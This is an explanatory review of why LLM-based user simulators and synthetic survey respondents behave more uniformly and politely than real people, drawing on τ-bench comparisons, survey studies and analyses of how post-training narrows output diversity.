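# Behavioural diversity in LLM-based user simulation: why simulated users behave alike, and how to measure and widen their range

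## Simulated users and what it means for them to behave differently

A user simulator is a language model that plays the user in a conversation with an AI assistant or agent (an assistant that can also act, for instance by looking up an order or issuing a refund). Developers use simulators because real conversations take time and money to collect, and because they want to rerun the same test whenever the assistant changes. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) traces user simulation from statistical models of user behaviour in the 1990s to the "agenda-based" simulators of the 2000s, which followed hand-written rules. Today a developer usually takes a chat model trained to be a helpful assistant and prompts it to act as a person who wants something. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) criticises this practice because it found that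 better assistants are worse at simulating users.

Behavioural diversity is variation across a population in what users do, including how they ask, what they disclose and when, whether they object, and when they give up. Simulated users tend to be uniformly polite, forthcoming and slow to anger. A developer who tests an assistant only with such users learns little about how it handles people who behave differently.

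### How a user simulator runs

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) uses a short, fairly typical setup. It starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation. The prompt assigns the model the role of user simulator and gives it a user goal, a description of what the simulated user wants. The next few lines describe users as lazy typists who make typos and spread information over several turns, and instruct the model not to overdo any of this. The last line gives a stop signal, a fixed string that the model should output once it has reached the goal.

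The simulator then writes an opening message, and a second model, the assistant, replies. The simulator receives its prompt again with the conversation so far and writes the next message. This loop continues until the stop signal appears or the conversation reaches a maximum length.

Chat models learn from transcripts in which they write the assistant's side, so to make one play the user, the developer's code swaps the labels. It puts the agent's replies in the user slot and the simulator's own earlier messages in the assistant slot. *ToolSandbox* (2024), which presents a benchmark for models that use tools, reports that this role reversal confused the simulator, which in one recorded failure began acting as the assistant. The simulator followed instructions better when the agent was described to it as another user, "User B". In another failure, the goal mentioned only postponing a reminder,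 and the simulator made up the reminder's content when the agent asked. The ToolSandbox prompt has a section on what the user should and should not know, which is meant to limit this kind of invention.

The stop rule affects whether a simulated user can give up, which is one of the behaviours a developer would most like to see. The prompt of Mehri and colleagues allows the simulator to leave when it has fulfilled its goal but includes no instructions for leaving dissatisfied. Other designs treat stopping as a separate decision. *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing recommender systems, includes a simulator that answers a separate prompt at each turn about whether to continue. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) stores the simulator's private state and stopping data apart from the message the assistant sees, and its prompt specifies that a natural decision to stop is not a grade of the assistant.

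### One goal, two customers

Many studies of simulated users run on the same customer-service test, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In each task, a simulated customer talks to an agent that can read and change a company database and must follow a written policy. The agent passes if the database ends in the one correct state and its messages included the information the customer needed. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) both used *τ-bench* to compare simulated users with human ones.

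In one of the retail tasks, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more, and she wants to know both amounts. The instruction ends by describing her manner: "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief."

Suppose two simulated customers receive that goal without the closing sentence. The first opens with the order number, lists all three items, asks what each option would save, and accepts the return when the agent explains that the shop allows one return or one exchange per order. The second writes that she wants to send something back. She names the bottle only when the agent asks, brings up the chair halfway through the return, disputes the rule, and leaves. If she leaves before confirming, the database never changes and the agent fails.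 Both customers want the same thing, so the second conversation is harder only because of how she behaves.

τ-bench describes the user's goal and manner in the same paragraph, so a developer cannot change one without rewriting the other. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), separates them by adding a field for a persona, which is text in the simulator's prompt that says who the user is or how the user acts. It randomly assigned each task in its new telecom domain no persona, an "Easy" persona familiar with the domain, or a "Hard" persona with little technical knowledge.

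### What developers use simulated users for

Besides scoring agents, as in τ-bench, developers use simulated users to train assistants. They either keep the simulated conversations as training examples or let the assistant learn by trial and error, talking to the simulator and receiving a reward. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a prompted role-playing model as the dominant type of simulator for training. The most common version needs a role description and a goal but no human data. Variants take the opening message from a real conversation or add personas.

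Simulated people also stand in for participants in opinion polls, market research and social science, where they often answer questions without holding a conversation. Product research is partly a survey and partly a test. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) showed simulated customers a fictional meal-delivery app that charges $140 a week and delivers in fixed time windows, then collected their complaints. Some pointed out that flatmates share a fridge, and that older customers may need to order by landline.

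Judging whether any such population resembles real users requires a reference population, meaning real users whose conversations serve as the comparison. Studies in this literature repeatedly use WildChat, a public dataset. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's chat models to people who agreed to the release of their conversations. They gathered 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages from about 205,000 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. Only about 41% of the conversations go beyond one exchange, so most show how people ask but not how they react to an answer. Mehri and colleagues add that Hugging Face, which hosted the service, probably attracted unusually many people in software.

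### Kinds of variation that are easy to confuse

A test set can look varied because its users have different goals, even if they behave alike. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 telecom tasks by combining a small stock of faults, but only the three persona settings change the customer's manner. Isolating differences in behaviour requires keeping the goal fixed. Mehri and colleagues do this by extracting a goal from each real conversation and giving the same goals to every simulator they compare. This separation is harder when one profile contains both the user's goal and personality. *Know You First and Be You Better* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) classes goals and task details as "objective facts", along with age and occupation, and classes personality and language style as "subjective characteristics". Drawing a new profile from this scheme therefore changes both what the user wants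 and how the user acts.

Reruns are a second source of apparent variety. A language model samples its words, so the same prompt gives a different conversation each time. Yao and colleagues use this to test consistency by rerunning each task with the agent's randomness set to zero and the customer's at a normal level. The best agent they tested, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single try, but the chance that it solved the same task eight times out of eight was below 25%. Small differences in what a customer writes evidently affect whether an agent succeeds. But a thousand reruns of the Mei Davis prompt still simulate only one customer. A developer can check whether personas add variety beyond this by running each of them several times. If conversations differ no more between personas than between reruns of a single persona, the personas have added nothing.

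Real people vary from one day to the next as well, but the data rarely show how much. WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled internet address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) filtered a larger release of the dataset to 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, about 1.4 each, and treats results about individual users with caution.

Some of the variation between conversations is error, where the simulator departs from its instructions. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 40% for the simulated customer in τ-bench's retail domain, with 12% critical errors, compared with 16% and 6% in their telecom domain. In the telecom domain, the customer operates a mock phone through tools, and the phone's state constrains what the customer can report. Barres and colleagues consider the resulting predictability a gain, which it is for scoring agents. Someone building a varied population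 also wants fewer departures from the goal, but without losing different ways of pursuing it.

Simulated users can also differ in wording without differing in conduct. The simulator prompt of Mehri and colleagues includes instructions to make typos, which changes the wording, and to spread information over several turns, which changes what the user does. Users with a thousand different spelling habits may all disclose everything on request and accept the first refusal. Similar wording can also hide differences in conduct. When Mehri and colleagues compared raw transcripts, simulated users looked close to real ones because both discussed the same topics in similar words. The gap appeared once a language model had described each user's behaviour without reference to the topic. Wording and conduct still overlap, however. Mehri and colleagues count tone and verbosity as behaviour, with some reason,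 since a customer who writes four words has usually also withheld something.

A persona may behave differently in a conversation than its questionnaire answers suggest. For example, it can strongly agree that it argues with shop staff and then thank an agent for refusing a refund. Paglieri and colleagues built their method on questionnaires. Their personas answer on a five-point scale, with their memory cleared after every question, so no answer can be a reaction to an assistant's behaviour. They then looked for the same variety in open-ended scenes, including the aftermath of a car crash. Personas from the simpler methods stayed courteous towards the distracted driver who had hit them, while those from the new method showed a range of reactions, including open frustration. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes largely from reading examples, and Paglieri and colleagues call measuring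 behavioural diversity in free text a fundamental challenge for the field.

### Diversity and fidelity

A simulated population can be diverse without being realistic. Suppose a developer creates a thousand customers and gives each a different oddity, such as speaking only in questions, demanding a refund in verse, or changing the order with every message. These customers vary widely, but no shop has ever had customers like them. If the developer instead runs one believable customer a thousand times, courteous and a little vague about her order number, each transcript is plausible on its own, but the population is useless as a picture of the shop's customers because it lacks their variety.

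Fidelity, the resemblance to real users, is therefore separate from diversity, and checking simulated users one at a time does not measure their range. Paglieri and colleagues gave a model only a name for each of 100 personas, had the personas complete a standard personality inventory, and compared the answers with those of 1,000 people. Every persona fell within the human range, but together they covered only 28.1% of it. Personas from the best generator covered 62.9%, though 2% of them fell outside the range, and a fresh sample of real people covered 91.1%. The name-only personas showed the same pattern in the meal-delivery test, where they had the highest plausibility rating, 4.96 out of 5, but raised the fewest of the known complaints, 15.7%.

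This failure is usually called mode collapse, which means that a model gives a few typical outputs far more often than they occur in the distribution it should represent. Mehri and colleagues describe the general problem with two terms from work on image generators, recall and precision. A simulator has low recall if it leaves out things that real users do, and low precision if it does things that real users rarely do. The thousand copies have low recall and the thousand eccentrics have low precision, but one population can have both problems. In survey simulation, *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) found that some models clustered around typical profiles and others went outside the human range.

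That paper also shows how a simulated population can match the real one on averages and still be wrong. One of its comparison methods draws the answer to each question independently, so a respondent's answers are unrelated to one another. On a common summary score, this method did about as well as one half of the human sample does when compared with the other half. A simulated population of shop customers would have the same fault if it had the right share of terse people and the right share of people who dispute a refusal, but hardly anyone who did both. In the real shop, most of the people who argue are terse.

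### Support coverage and density matching

A designer can build a simulated population to cover the range of user behaviour or to match its frequencies. Support coverage is the share of possible or real behaviours that appear at least once in the simulated population. Density matching means reproducing how often each behaviour occurs among real users.

Some invented figures show how much the two aims differ. If 2% of a shop's customers walk away at the first refusal, a population of 50 that draws behaviours at their true rates has a 36% chance of containing no such customer (0.98 to the power of 50), so the test may never show how the agent handles them. A population built for coverage might include five. If the agent succeeds with 90% of patient customers and 20% of those who walk away, its average success rate is 83% over the coverage population but would be 88.6% with the shop's actual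 customers. The coverage population therefore reveals the weakness but overstates its effect on the average.

Paglieri and colleagues argue for putting coverage first because a population that covers the full range can always be resampled to match any target frequencies. Weighting the five impatient customers back down to 2% does recover the 88.6%, but this requires knowing the 2%, which only data on real users can provide. Coverage also depends on which dimensions somebody chose to measure, typically two or three per questionnaire in their work, so a kind of customer who differs on some other dimension can be missing without lowering the score.

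Stress tests need coverage, because rare users may cause the worst failures and their frequency hardly matters while the developer is still looking for those failures. Mehri and colleagues accept that a simulator built for stress testing may rightly differ from real users. Early product research also needs coverage, because a complaint is worth knowing about whether one customer in ten would make it or one in a thousand. Forecasts need density matching, whether they estimate the success rate after launch, the share of customers who will ask for a human, or the percentage who would buy. τ-bench scores are not such forecasts, because the benchmark's tasks don't follow any real shop's mix of requests or tempers. In survey work, combinations of answers must also occur at realistic rates. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) suggests that synthetic respondents may be suitable for pretesting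 a concept or the wording of a question, but argues that matching averages is not enough when a study depends on differences among people within one segment.

Training an assistant calls for simulated users who cover rare behaviours but still reflect how common each behaviour is. Without impatient users in training, an assistant gets no practice with them, but if it meets few other users, it may learn to treat everyone as about to leave. Wang and colleagues try to achieve both aims with a sampler that draws user profiles roughly as often as they occur in real conversations and recombines neighbouring profiles to fill in the rare cases.

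## How the range of simulated behaviour differs from that of real people

The most direct way to find out how simulated users differ from people is to give both the same tasks and the same agent. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues did this with the 165 retail and airline tasks in τ-bench, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent. They hired 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, to play the customer. Each participant read a task instruction and some role-playing rules, chatted with the agent, and ended the conversation when the task seemed finished. Three people attempted each task. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks.

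### What simulated customers do differently

People wrote messages of three words or fewer 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. Words such as "please", "thanks" or "sorry" appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's.

In one retail task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". When the agent later asked which order it was, the participant wrote "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the first question in full sentences and added that it did not remember the order number. Its last message confirmed the item, the order and the refund method and thanked the agent. GPT-4o needed three messages and the human eight, though an authentication error caused some of the extra ones.

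The human user and the user simulated by GPT-4o also reacted differently when something went wrong. In an airline task, the agent opened a reservation for a different trip. The human replied "No" and wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised, asked the agent to help find the right booking, and told it to add three bags to a reservation that the agent had just said was for the wrong route. Zhou and colleagues found that people used accusing language more often than simulators, with remarks such as "This is ridiculous".

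On other behaviours, some simulators exceeded the human rate and others fell below it. GPT-4o expressed doubt in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%. UserLM-8b, a small model trained specifically to play users, did so in only 3.0%, and it averaged 4.8 names, numbers and codes per message, against 2.6 for people. GPT-4o changed its approach ("on second thought...") in 19.1% of messages, against 8.4% for people. But on a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini changed its approach less often than people did, and it used emotional words as often as they did, in 1.3% of messages. The word counts therefore don't fully support the description of simulators as never expressing real frustration, though the evidence on politeness and missing fragments is firmer.

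These figures are population averages, and some are more informative about the population's range than others. A rate near zero means that a behaviour is almost missing, so a test with GPT-4o customers will include hardly anyone who answers in fragments. A politeness rate of 49% is harder to interpret, because it could come from a uniform population in which every customer is polite in about half of their messages, or from a varied one in which about half of the customers are always polite and the rest never are.

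Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, also differ from people. The comparison included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an overall index of resemblance to people. One batch of people scored 92.7 when compared with the others.

### Effects on agent success

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" because the simulated customers volunteer what the agent needs and keep cooperating when it makes errors. The agent succeeded less often with the four models trained to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. The researchers attribute these lower rates to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions, so the rates don't show that these models are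 more realistic. A developer who sees an agent score lower with a new simulator should therefore check whether the simulated customer has become more demanding or has lost track of the task.

"Success" here means that the agent passed τ-bench's automatic check, but customers often judged the outcome differently. They considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. The 63.6% success rate is therefore not the share of satisfied customers, though it can still be used to compare people with simulators because the same check applied to both. Model ratings are also a poor substitute for customers' opinions. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants and scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than they did on a three-point scale.

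Zhou and colleagues list several limitations. Their participants were crowd workers playing a role, with no purifier to return and no money at stake. All lived in the United States, and 89% reported English as their primary language. The behaviour counts come from word lists and text patterns, which can misclassify a message. The counts for frustration and accusation cover all messages, so they don't show how customers react to a particular error. The participants also talked to only one agent, although the ranking of simulators stayed largely the same when the researchers reran five of them with a different agent.

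The quality filter may also have made the measured gap smaller than the true one. A language model read each human conversation and rejected those in which the participant seemed careless or had made too little effort. An author checked 51 conversations by hand and accepted six of the 15 that the filter rejected. A real customer who types little and leaves early can look much like a careless participant, so the filter may have removed some of the behaviour that simulators lack.

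### Which people simulated users resemble

Simulators represent some people better than others, and comparing them with people in general can hide this. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age bands. Participants in the other countries were aged 18 to 34. Most groups had about 40 people. The researchers removed cues about identity and personality from the task instructions and used GPT-4o as the agent throughout.

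The choice of simulator affected the agent's measured success rate. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest and lowest rates differ by almost nine percentage points, so a developer who changes the simulator between two versions of an agent could easily mistake the effect for an improvement in the agent.

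The human participants attempted 18 of these tasks. To choose them, Seshadri and colleagues ran every task five times with GPT-4o as the simulated customer and took three tasks at each level of success, from zero to five successful runs. The average success rate with simulated customers on this set is therefore 50%. With speakers of Standard American English it was 50.6%, close to the simulated average, but with speakers of African American Vernacular English it was 39.4%, more than ten points lower than the simulator suggested. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The gap between dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

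Even for the best-represented group, simulated success matched human success on average but not on individual tasks. The researchers compared the two at each difficulty level, and the gaps, ignoring direction, averaged 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Part of any such gap is noise, because five runs measure a task's difficulty only roughly. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, a task that failed all five might succeed about one time in seven on further runs. But this noise affects all groups alike, so it can't explain why the gap is so much larger for one dialect.

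Simulated customers were again more polite than people, using courteous words in 39.2% of their messages against 19.9%. They also asked more questions, in 18.8% of messages against 9.8%, and Nigerian participants asked them in only 4.3%. People and simulators sent similar numbers of messages, with similar numbers of words per message. People may follow a two-word reply with a long explanation, so these averages can match even if simulators rarely send such short replies. The result may therefore be compatible with the long-windedness that Zhou and colleagues report.

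Narrow behaviour also changes what a developer learns from failures. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. The user alone was at fault in 62.2% of the failures with people, which the researchers attribute to ambiguity, misunderstanding and half-followed instructions. A developer who tests only with simulators will see many cases where the agent mishandles a clear request, and fewer where it should have noticed that the customer was confused. It is uncertain how far this applies elsewhere, since the study covers one agent, one kind of shop and conversations in English.

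### Narrow answers in surveys and product research

Research with simulated survey participants, usually called synthetic respondents, covers more groups and topics than the customer-service studies. In this research too, a simulated population can look right overall but lack variety.

*Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents*, published in October 2026 by Nielsen Norman Group, a user experience (UX) research and training firm, compares people's answers to a survey question with those of simulated users. The firm had asked 604 technology and design professionals which field best describes the work of turning insights about people's needs into product recommendations. It then put the same question to 120 synthetic respondents from a commercial platform, which gave each one an age, a job, a cultural background and personality traits. Both groups favoured UX terms, which 84% of the synthetic respondents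 and about 70% of the people used. A team that wanted only the most popular name would have reached the same conclusion from either group.

The synthetic respondents, however, gave far fewer distinct answers. An AI-written summary by Pipeline Mag (2026) reports a dozen labels from them and more than 50 from people. Some of that difference comes from sample size, because 604 people will produce more rare answers than 120 even if both samples come from the same population. The platform also interviewed its synthetic respondents, sometimes rewording the question, whereas the people filled in a survey. But the varied profiles evidently did not produce the variety of answers that people gave.

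In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center tested "digital twins", simulated respondents built from profile information. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter by the same team, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), reports that synthetic respondents made some answers look almost universal and also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups.

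### Too alike within groups, and too similar or too different between them

A simulator that gives every customer the most common answer for their age group can either exaggerate or erase differences between groups. Suppose, as an invented example, that a shop asks its customers whether they prefer phone or chat, and 55% of older customers and 45% of younger ones choose the phone. The simulator will have all the older customers choose the phone and all the younger ones choose chat, which turns a difference of 10 percentage points into one of 100. If instead 90% of older customers and 60% of younger ones prefer the phone, the simulator will have everybody choose it, and a difference of 30 points disappears. In both cases, simulated customers in the same age group agree with one another far too much. Whether the groups look too different or too similar depends on whether they share a most common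 answer.

There is good evidence that simulated respondents agree with each other more than real people do. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found this by comparing predictions registered in advance with the answers people later gave. The excess agreement appeared even though the predicted average was within 0.10 of the human average, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 14 of 22 questions. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) lists a similar problem with older models, a 2024 result in which answers from the same profile varied much less than those of real people. In that study, 48% of the estimated relationships between respondents' characteristics and their answers differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those pointed in the opposite direction.

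In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured how much models exaggerate differences between groups. They gave four models the demographic details of real respondents to two large surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries, and calculated how much of the variation in answers group membership explained. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. The simulated differences between groups were two to four times too large. A team using the models to find the group most in favour of something would have picked the wrong one in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. Such a mistake does little harm where real groups hardly differ, but the inflated gap would make the choice look important. Larger models were no better.

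Other studies found the opposite error, with simulated groups more alike than real ones. Pipeline Mag reports that in the UX survey, 93% of synthetic product managers used UX terms, against 44% of real ones, which made the synthetic ones much more like everyone else than real product managers are. *Necessary for What?* (2026) varied the demographic details given to synthetic respondents and found that models preserved differences in groups' circumstances but shrank or reversed differences in their attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin.

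*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compares three leading models' answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada on seven topics, for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Depending on the topic, the models shrank the differences between groups or exaggerated them, and they rarely reproduced which groups differ most. Assigning every group the survey's average answer was more accurate than using the models' answers. The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

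These results rule out a simple correction, such as halving every difference that a simulated population shows, because the direction of the error changes with the topic and the model. Ratto found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. The kind of question does not reliably predict the error either. Ratto found that on some questions models erased group differences in access to services and other lived experience, whereas *Necessary for What?* found that differences in circumstances survived.

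Models' tendency to give a group's most common answer explains only part of this difference. A model may also be wrong about what that answer is, or treat a detail as relevant when it is not. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tests this by changing one demographic detail in a profile at a time. The models' answers changed with every detail, sometimes in ways that real people's answers do not, but overall they still covered too narrow a range.

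A simulated group can also be too divided. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes a model whose answers for Democrats, Republicans and independents were all too close to an even split. Where most real Democrats agree, the simulated ones therefore disagree with each other too much. The model's error was 6.6 points for the whole sample but 13.8 for Democrats. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but the pattern is still a reason not to assume that simulated groups are always too uniform.

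Synthetic respondents are sometimes right about groups. In the test with advance predictions, they anticipated which questions would divide people, and in which direction, for three of the four group divisions studied. But a developer who gives simulated customers ages, jobs or nationalities should not treat the resulting differences in behaviour as findings about real customers. An "older customer" persona may act exactly like the others, or be confused by technology in every conversation. The developer needs a small sample of real customers from the same groups to tell which of these errors has occurred.

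### Signs of a narrow population

The signs below matter only when they appear throughout a set of transcripts, since many real customers are polite and well organised. Twenty conversations with five customer messages each should contain about 29 fragments at the human rate that Zhou and colleagues measured, and about one at GPT-4o's rate. Besides counting the signs, it helps to compare the customers with one another. If every customer objects exactly once and then gives in, the number of objections may look realistic even though the customers all behave alike.

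- The opening message gives everything. Customers state their name, order number, items and preferred refund before the agent has asked. On the 50-task subset, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, while people put 32% there.

- Conversations end with thanks and a farewell, even when the agent has refused the request or made a mistake.

- There are no fragments. Nobody answers with a bare "no", or types a name and ZIP code without a sentence around them. Punctuation can give the simulator away too: dashes appeared in 59% of GPT-5-mini's messages on those tasks and 1.7% of people's.

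- Nobody pushes back. After a refusal or an error, customers apologise, rephrase or accept. They don't repeat the demand, question the rule or ridicule the agent. Stanford's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, which compares simulated and real replies to a post, notes that the simulated ones agreed or disagreed for very similar reasons, while many real people mocked the poster.

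- Nobody gives up. Every customer stays until the agent has settled the matter, however long it takes. Google Research's *ConvApparel* names unusual patience as a common fault of simulators. In an earlier Nielsen Norman Group test that Radical Product describes, a synthetic user said it had completed all its online courses, while real users often had not. The τ-bench studies are a poor guide to how often customers should leave, because their participants were paid to carry out the task. A developer has to take that rate from real conversation logs.

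- Nobody lacks information. Customers know the exact product names and understand each question the first time. Simulated respondents in surveys have a similar fault: FlowingData quotes a comparison by G. Elliott Morris and Verasight in which they almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of people did.

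## Why simulated users converge on the same behaviour

The chat models that play users go through two phases of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and continues with preference training, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that raters like. Many models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

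Researchers have attributed the uniformity of model output to several parts of this process and to how developers prompt the finished model. These explanations are compatible, and more than one is probably correct. But much of the evidence comes from poems, stories and maths problems, so applying it to simulated customers takes some inference.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Preference training may narrow a model because raters favour text that feels familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and derive what it does to a model. Let B(y) be the probability that the base model gives to a reply y, which serves as a measure of how familiar the reply is. If raters respond to both quality and familiarity, the reward that the model learns from is

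reward(y) = quality(y) + α × log B(y)

where α is the strength of the raters' taste for the familiar. Preference training looks for a model that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the base model. It therefore subtracts a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the tuned model's probabilities differ from the base model's. This problem has a known solution. The tuned model's probability T(y) is proportional to

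B(y) × exp(reward(y) / β)

Putting the first formula into the second turns the familiarity term into an extra power of B(y), so T(y) is proportional to

B(y)^γ × exp(quality(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several replies are equally good, the quality factor is the same for all of them and cancels out, leaving the base model's distribution raised to the power γ. This exponent is above one whenever raters have any preference for familiar replies.

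In an invented example, an agent refuses a refund. The base model has the customer accept with probability 0.5, dispute the refusal with probability 0.3 and leave with probability 0.2. If α is twice β, each probability is raised to the power 3. The results are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The three reactions keep their order, but the share of customers who leave falls from 20% to 5%.

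To check whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to score an answer as more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. However, equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so some of this effect may reflect a preference for clearer writing rather than familiar text. The estimates also depend on the rating scale and on averaging over the words in each answer, so a developer can't use them in the formula to find γ for a particular model.

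A larger problem for user simulation is that typicality bias can explain why simulated users resemble one another, but not why the shared trait is politeness. The formula predicts more of whatever was already most likely under the base model. Real customers are often curt, so a model that exaggerated their most common habits should be curt too, yet simulated customers are wordy and courteous. The raters also judged an assistant's answers, not a customer's messages.

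### Rewards that favour a single answer

Narrowing can occur even if raters have no such bias. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same solution and compare two replies, a and b:

T(a) / T(b) = B(a) / B(b) × exp((reward(a) − reward(b)) / β)

A small difference in reward therefore becomes a large difference in probability when the penalty is weak. If reply a earns 0.01 more than reply b and β is 0.1, the tuned model favours a by an extra factor of only 1.1. If β is 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues use as an example of weak regularisation, the factor is about 22,000, and the model almost never produces reply b.

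When two replies earn the same reward, the exponential equals one and their ratio stays as it was in the base model. Weakening the penalty doesn't change that ratio. Equal rewards are common in reinforcement learning with checkable answers, where every correct solution earns the same reward. In user simulation, a type of customer that was rare in the base model would stay rare even if the reward treated all customers alike.

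Researchers disagree somewhat about where the pressure to converge comes from. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward and treats the KL penalty as only opposing it. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that, without the penalty, a model that always gives the same one of several equally good answers earns as much reward as a model that varies them, so the objective does nothing to preserve variety.

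When asked 10,000 times for a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named more than 10% of the people Astrid. This repetition matters to anyone who uses a model to invent personas.

These arguments describe the model that training would produce if it ran to the optimum. Real training stops earlier, so experiments are needed to measure how much variety it has removed by then.

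### Which stage of training removes the variety

The most detailed experiment uses Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 of these copies, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks including summaries, code, maths, stories and contested questions about values. Each model answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between answers to the same prompt.

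They followed three versions of the model. "Think" writes out its reasoning before it answers, "Instruct" answers directly, and "RL-Zero" is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table gives the change in diversity at each training stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
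|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | only stage | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its diversity during fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, before any preference training. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and then trained on 2.2 million examples from a broader range of sources. This second round of fine-tuning recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, which suggests that the narrow range of sources in the first round caused much of the loss. But the two sets of examples also differ in content and format, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

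Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had another open model family, Tulu 3, continue poems. On their measure, diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Typicality bias in preference ratings can't explain the first and larger drop, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't use those ratings.

RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety even though its training had no KL penalty, which is hard to explain if maximising reward causes collapse quickly. But training also improved it less. It solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think, and judges preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. It may have stayed varied partly because training changed it so little.

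On a story-writing task, Think's score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 after post-training, while its score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A developer who measured the diversity of simulated customers by counting distinct phrases could therefore wrongly conclude that post-training had made them more diverse.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from narrowing among correct ones. Narrowing among correct answers made up less than 10% of the loss on one set of coding problems, but 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. Removing errors through training improves an assistant, but it may take away something a user simulator needs, because real customers misremember order numbers and misread questions.

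### Whether a prompt can restore the lost range

If post-training has only changed what a model does by default, a better prompt should bring back the missing behaviour, but no persona will help if the model can no longer produce it.

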